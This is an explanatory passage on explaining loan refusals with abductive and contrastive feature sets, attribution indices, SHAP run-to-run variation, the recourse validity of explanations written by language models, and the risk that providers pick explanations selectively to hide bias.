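People who receive several explanations may still rely on one. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants whose dashboard showed several types of explanation often settled on one type they found intuitive, then used the others to confirm it or ignored them. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), when an explanation based on a claim's content conflicted with one based on its social context, most participants leaned towards one, and a few felt stuck. {credit} and {bank} don't conflict, but an applicant who sees both might think that they do, or that both were necessary. The bank should therefore state that either was enough.

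The length of explanations is also a problem. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an earlier study of 100 people in which larger explanations led to slower responses and lower satisfaction. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), industrial experts skipped the detailed attribution breakdowns and went straight to the recommendation. But *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports a survey about the behaviour of autonomous software in which people preferred short explanations in some scenarios and full ones in others.

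Attribution scores also cause problems for users. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, experts found SHAP plots confusing and only partly suitable for contesting a decision. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 interactions between people and AI systems and found that explanations based on Shapley values made analysts more confident without improving their performance.

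### Three scores computed from the full list

The full list of explanations can be far too long for an applicant to read, so Biradar and colleagues summarize it with three indices that each give every feature one score. The Holler-Packel index counts the explanations that contain the feature. The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but weights each by 1 divided by its size. The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature.

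The table gives all three for the original loan rule and for the second rule, whose explanations are {bank}, {credit, age} and {credit, purpose}.

| Rule | Index | Age | Purpose | Credit | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original | Deegan-Packel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Original | Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
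| Second | Deegan-Packel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Under the second rule, credit's responsibility index falls to 1/2 because credit is no longer sufficient on its own, even though it now appears in two explanations.

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey independently developed formal feature attribution, which scores each feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. Biradar and colleagues note that this score corresponds to the Holler-Packel index, and a weighted version to the Deegan-Packel index. For the original loan rule, every feature has a share of 1/3.

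The choice of index can reverse a ranking. The earlier lender approves anyone with a good credit score, a good balance, or at least five of ten minor qualifications. For an applicant with all of these, each minor qualification belongs to 126 explanations and the credit score belongs to one. These counts are their Holler-Packel indices. The Deegan-Packel index is 25.2 for each minor qualification and 1 for the credit score. The responsibility index reverses the order, giving each minor qualification 1/5 and the credit score 1. The first two indices would badly mislead an applicant who wanted to know which single fact was enough.

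Biradar and colleagues justify each index by proving that it is the only one that meets a particular set of requirements. All three indices treat features with the same role equally, give zero to a feature that belongs to no explanation, and make a feature's score depend only on the explanations that contain it. Biradar and colleagues also prove that scores with these properties cannot always add up to 1, as Shapley values do for the loan. If a model checks only the credit score, credit must get 1 for the total to be 1. If the model also starts to accept a good balance as an alternative, {credit} is still the only explanation that contains credit, so credit keeps its score of 1. The balance has the same role and must also get 1, which makes the total 2.

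None of the three indices records which features appear together in an explanation. For the original loan, a reader who knew both the Holler-Packel and responsibility indices could work out the explanations, because age and purpose each belong to one explanation of size two and neither can be paired with any other feature. But even with all three sets of scores, a reader could not distinguish the two earlier lenders with symmetric rules, who pair a job, savings, a guarantor and property differently.

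### Scores and hidden bias

These scores can reveal that a model relies on a feature it should not use, even though they don't show how features combine. Biradar and colleagues tested this on the criminal-risk models described earlier, which rely on race but are designed to fool LIME or SHAP by switching to harmless features. They also tested similar models that rely on gender in the German Credit data. The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first.

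| Data and target of the deception | LIME or SHAP | Responsibility | Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk (race), LIME | 0% | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| Criminal risk (race), SHAP | 41.6% | 94.6% | 86.7% |
| German Credit (gender), LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In a fourth test, which aimed to deceive SHAP on German Credit, SHAP never ranked gender first.

The responsibility index looks best in the table, but it allows ties. In both criminal-risk tests, it ranked each of the two harmless features first or joint first in about 60% of cases, compared with about 15% for the other two indices. One likely reason is that race and the harmless features sometimes lead to the same prediction. Fixing all of them then guarantees that prediction whether or not the model classifies the input as artificial, so they can share the same smallest explanation and get equal scores.

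These models were built to exploit the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use, so the results do not show how the methods compare on ordinary models. The indices also had the advantage of a complete list of explanations, which would have revealed the role of race without any scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence for exact enumeration than for a particular index.

### Reporting the spread over several runs

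When exact enumeration is impractical and a bank uses SHAP, Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs instead of presenting one run as the explanation. They illustrate this with the refused German Credit applicant whose top three features changed from run to run. Part of their five-run report looks like this:

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
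|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Amount borrowed | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |

An analyst can see that the order is unreliable, which a single run would not have shown. The extra runs can take a long time, since one set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers in another dataset took about 24 hours on one GPU. Hwang and colleagues leave open how to present this variation to non-experts.

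Such a report still doesn't list the alternatives. Hwang and colleagues give the example of treating a feature as stable if it is in the top three in at least four of five runs. For the original loan, with the 18-year-old baseline, credit and bank would be in the top three every time, and either age or purpose would be third. In most reports, credit and bank would therefore be the only stable features. The applicant could easily conclude that both were necessary, even though either was enough on its own.

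A better report for this use would show how often random deletion returned each subset, which would keep age and purpose together. But the bank should not present these frequencies as measures of importance, because the method is biased towards small subsets.

### What a refused applicant needs

An applicant who is refused a loan usually wants to know what to change. Suppose an 18-year-old with a credit score of 600 and a bank balance of 1,000 applies for a car loan. Under the original rule, the refusal has two abductive explanations, {age, credit, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank}. Either one guarantees a refusal, but neither shows which changes would be enough to avoid it. Raising the credit score above 700 would be enough, and so would raising the balance above 50,000. Turning 21 would not help if the loan were still for a car. The contrastive subsets, which are {credit}, {bank} and {age,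 purpose}, directly identify which features to change.

The stricter lender requires a good credit score, a good balance, and either an age over 20 or an educational purpose. For the same applicant, {credit}, {bank} and {age, purpose} are now the abductive explanations, each sufficient for a refusal. If the lender mentions only the credit score, the explanation is true, but if the applicant spends a year raising the score to 750, the lender will refuse again because of the balance.

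*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies this problem in explanations written by language models. An explanation is "recourse-valid" if some change to the features it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. A language model correctly cites the assets, but if the family reduces them and applies again, the home still makes it ineligible.

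The hitting-set theorem implies that acting on one abductive explanation of a refusal can succeed only if that explanation shares a feature with every other one. Arunkumar V checked this in seven rule systems for public benefits and computer access. In six of them, when several reasons applied, a person who acted on a single correct reason was still refused in 96% to 100% of cases. In the seventh, the reasons all shared a feature, so acting on any one of them was enough to reverse the refusal. These percentages give equal weight to every possible combination of facts, so they are not estimates for real applicants.

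Twenty language models wrote explanations for refusals that had several reasons. Explanations that covered one reason in full were recourse-valid 49% of the time, about as often as those that covered none in full (48%), while those that covered two or more were recourse-valid 75% of the time. Instructing a model to name every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. It also lengthened the small models' explanations from an average of 3.3 facts to 4.6, and most of these models cited more irrelevant facts.

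Asking three of the models to state exactly what the person should change hardly affected recourse validity. When Arunkumar V applied the proposed changes, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to an approval. A bank that can compute a contrastive subset should therefore include it in the letter instead of relying on the language model to find it.

Sometimes no useful change exists. If the 18-year-old wants a car and needs the money now, neither a better credit score nor a larger balance will satisfy the stricter lender. In the three benefit systems Arunkumar V examined, 45% to 86% of refusals with several reasons could be reversed only by changing the request or something the applicant could not reasonably change, such as citizenship. In these cases, citing a reason the applicant can fix would raise false hopes.

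Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, apply the same three indices to contrastive subsets. They argue that selecting a few subsets by hand discards useful information, while the full list can be exponentially long. But the scores are a poor guide to what an applicant should change. Under the stricter lender, the refused applicant's contrastive subsets are {age, credit, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank}, and the responsibility index is 1/3 for every feature. The applicant could not tell from this that the credit score and the balance both have to change, along with either age or purpose.

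### Choosing one explanation

A provider that chooses among several true explanations can pick the one that suits it best. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe how a bank could hide discrimination by telling an applicant to double their income instead of admitting that belonging to another demographic group would have changed the decision. The bank could also give practical advice to applicants it wants and give others advice they can't follow. An employer might tell an unsuccessful candidate to learn Python because it can sell advertising for a Python course. If a method's output varies between runs, the provider can rerun it until it gets a suitable explanation.

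Goethals and colleagues present these as possible scenarios, not documented cases. But they show how much choice a provider can have by comparing ten counterfactual explanation algorithms on one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One found no explanation. Of the others, one changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features.

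*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out that judges and regulators would struggle to decide whether a chosen explanation is acceptable, because there is no objective reason to prefer one plausible explanation to another. A sufficiency test doesn't remove this difficulty. If the stricter lender cites {credit} to avoid mentioning age, an auditor can confirm that {credit} is sufficient, but would need the other explanations to discover the selective reporting.

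There are still good reasons to report only one explanation. It is easier to read than a long list, and it may be all that an approved applicant wants. Biradar and colleagues cite earlier work by Audemard and colleagues that uses the explainer's preferences to select a "preferred" abductive explanation. These preferences could favour short explanations or familiar features. Security can be another reason. Arunkumar V notes that listing every reason for refusing access to a computer system could help an attacker probe its rules.

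The choice of explanations is easier to defend if the provider has to set the selection rule before seeing the case. Goethals and colleagues recommend that regulators require providers to disclose their explanation method and settings, and that independent auditors check them. A bank could also send the applicant a short list of explanations and keep the complete list, or as much of it as it has found, for the auditor.

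A bank that approves an application can reasonably give one explanation if it adds that others also apply. This is rarely enough for a refusal. Arunkumar V recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason or at least say that there is more than one. A refused applicant also needs to know which changes would together lead to approval. The stricter lender could explain this in one sentence: "To qualify, you need a credit score above 700 and a balance above 50,000, and you must either be over 20 or borrow for education."
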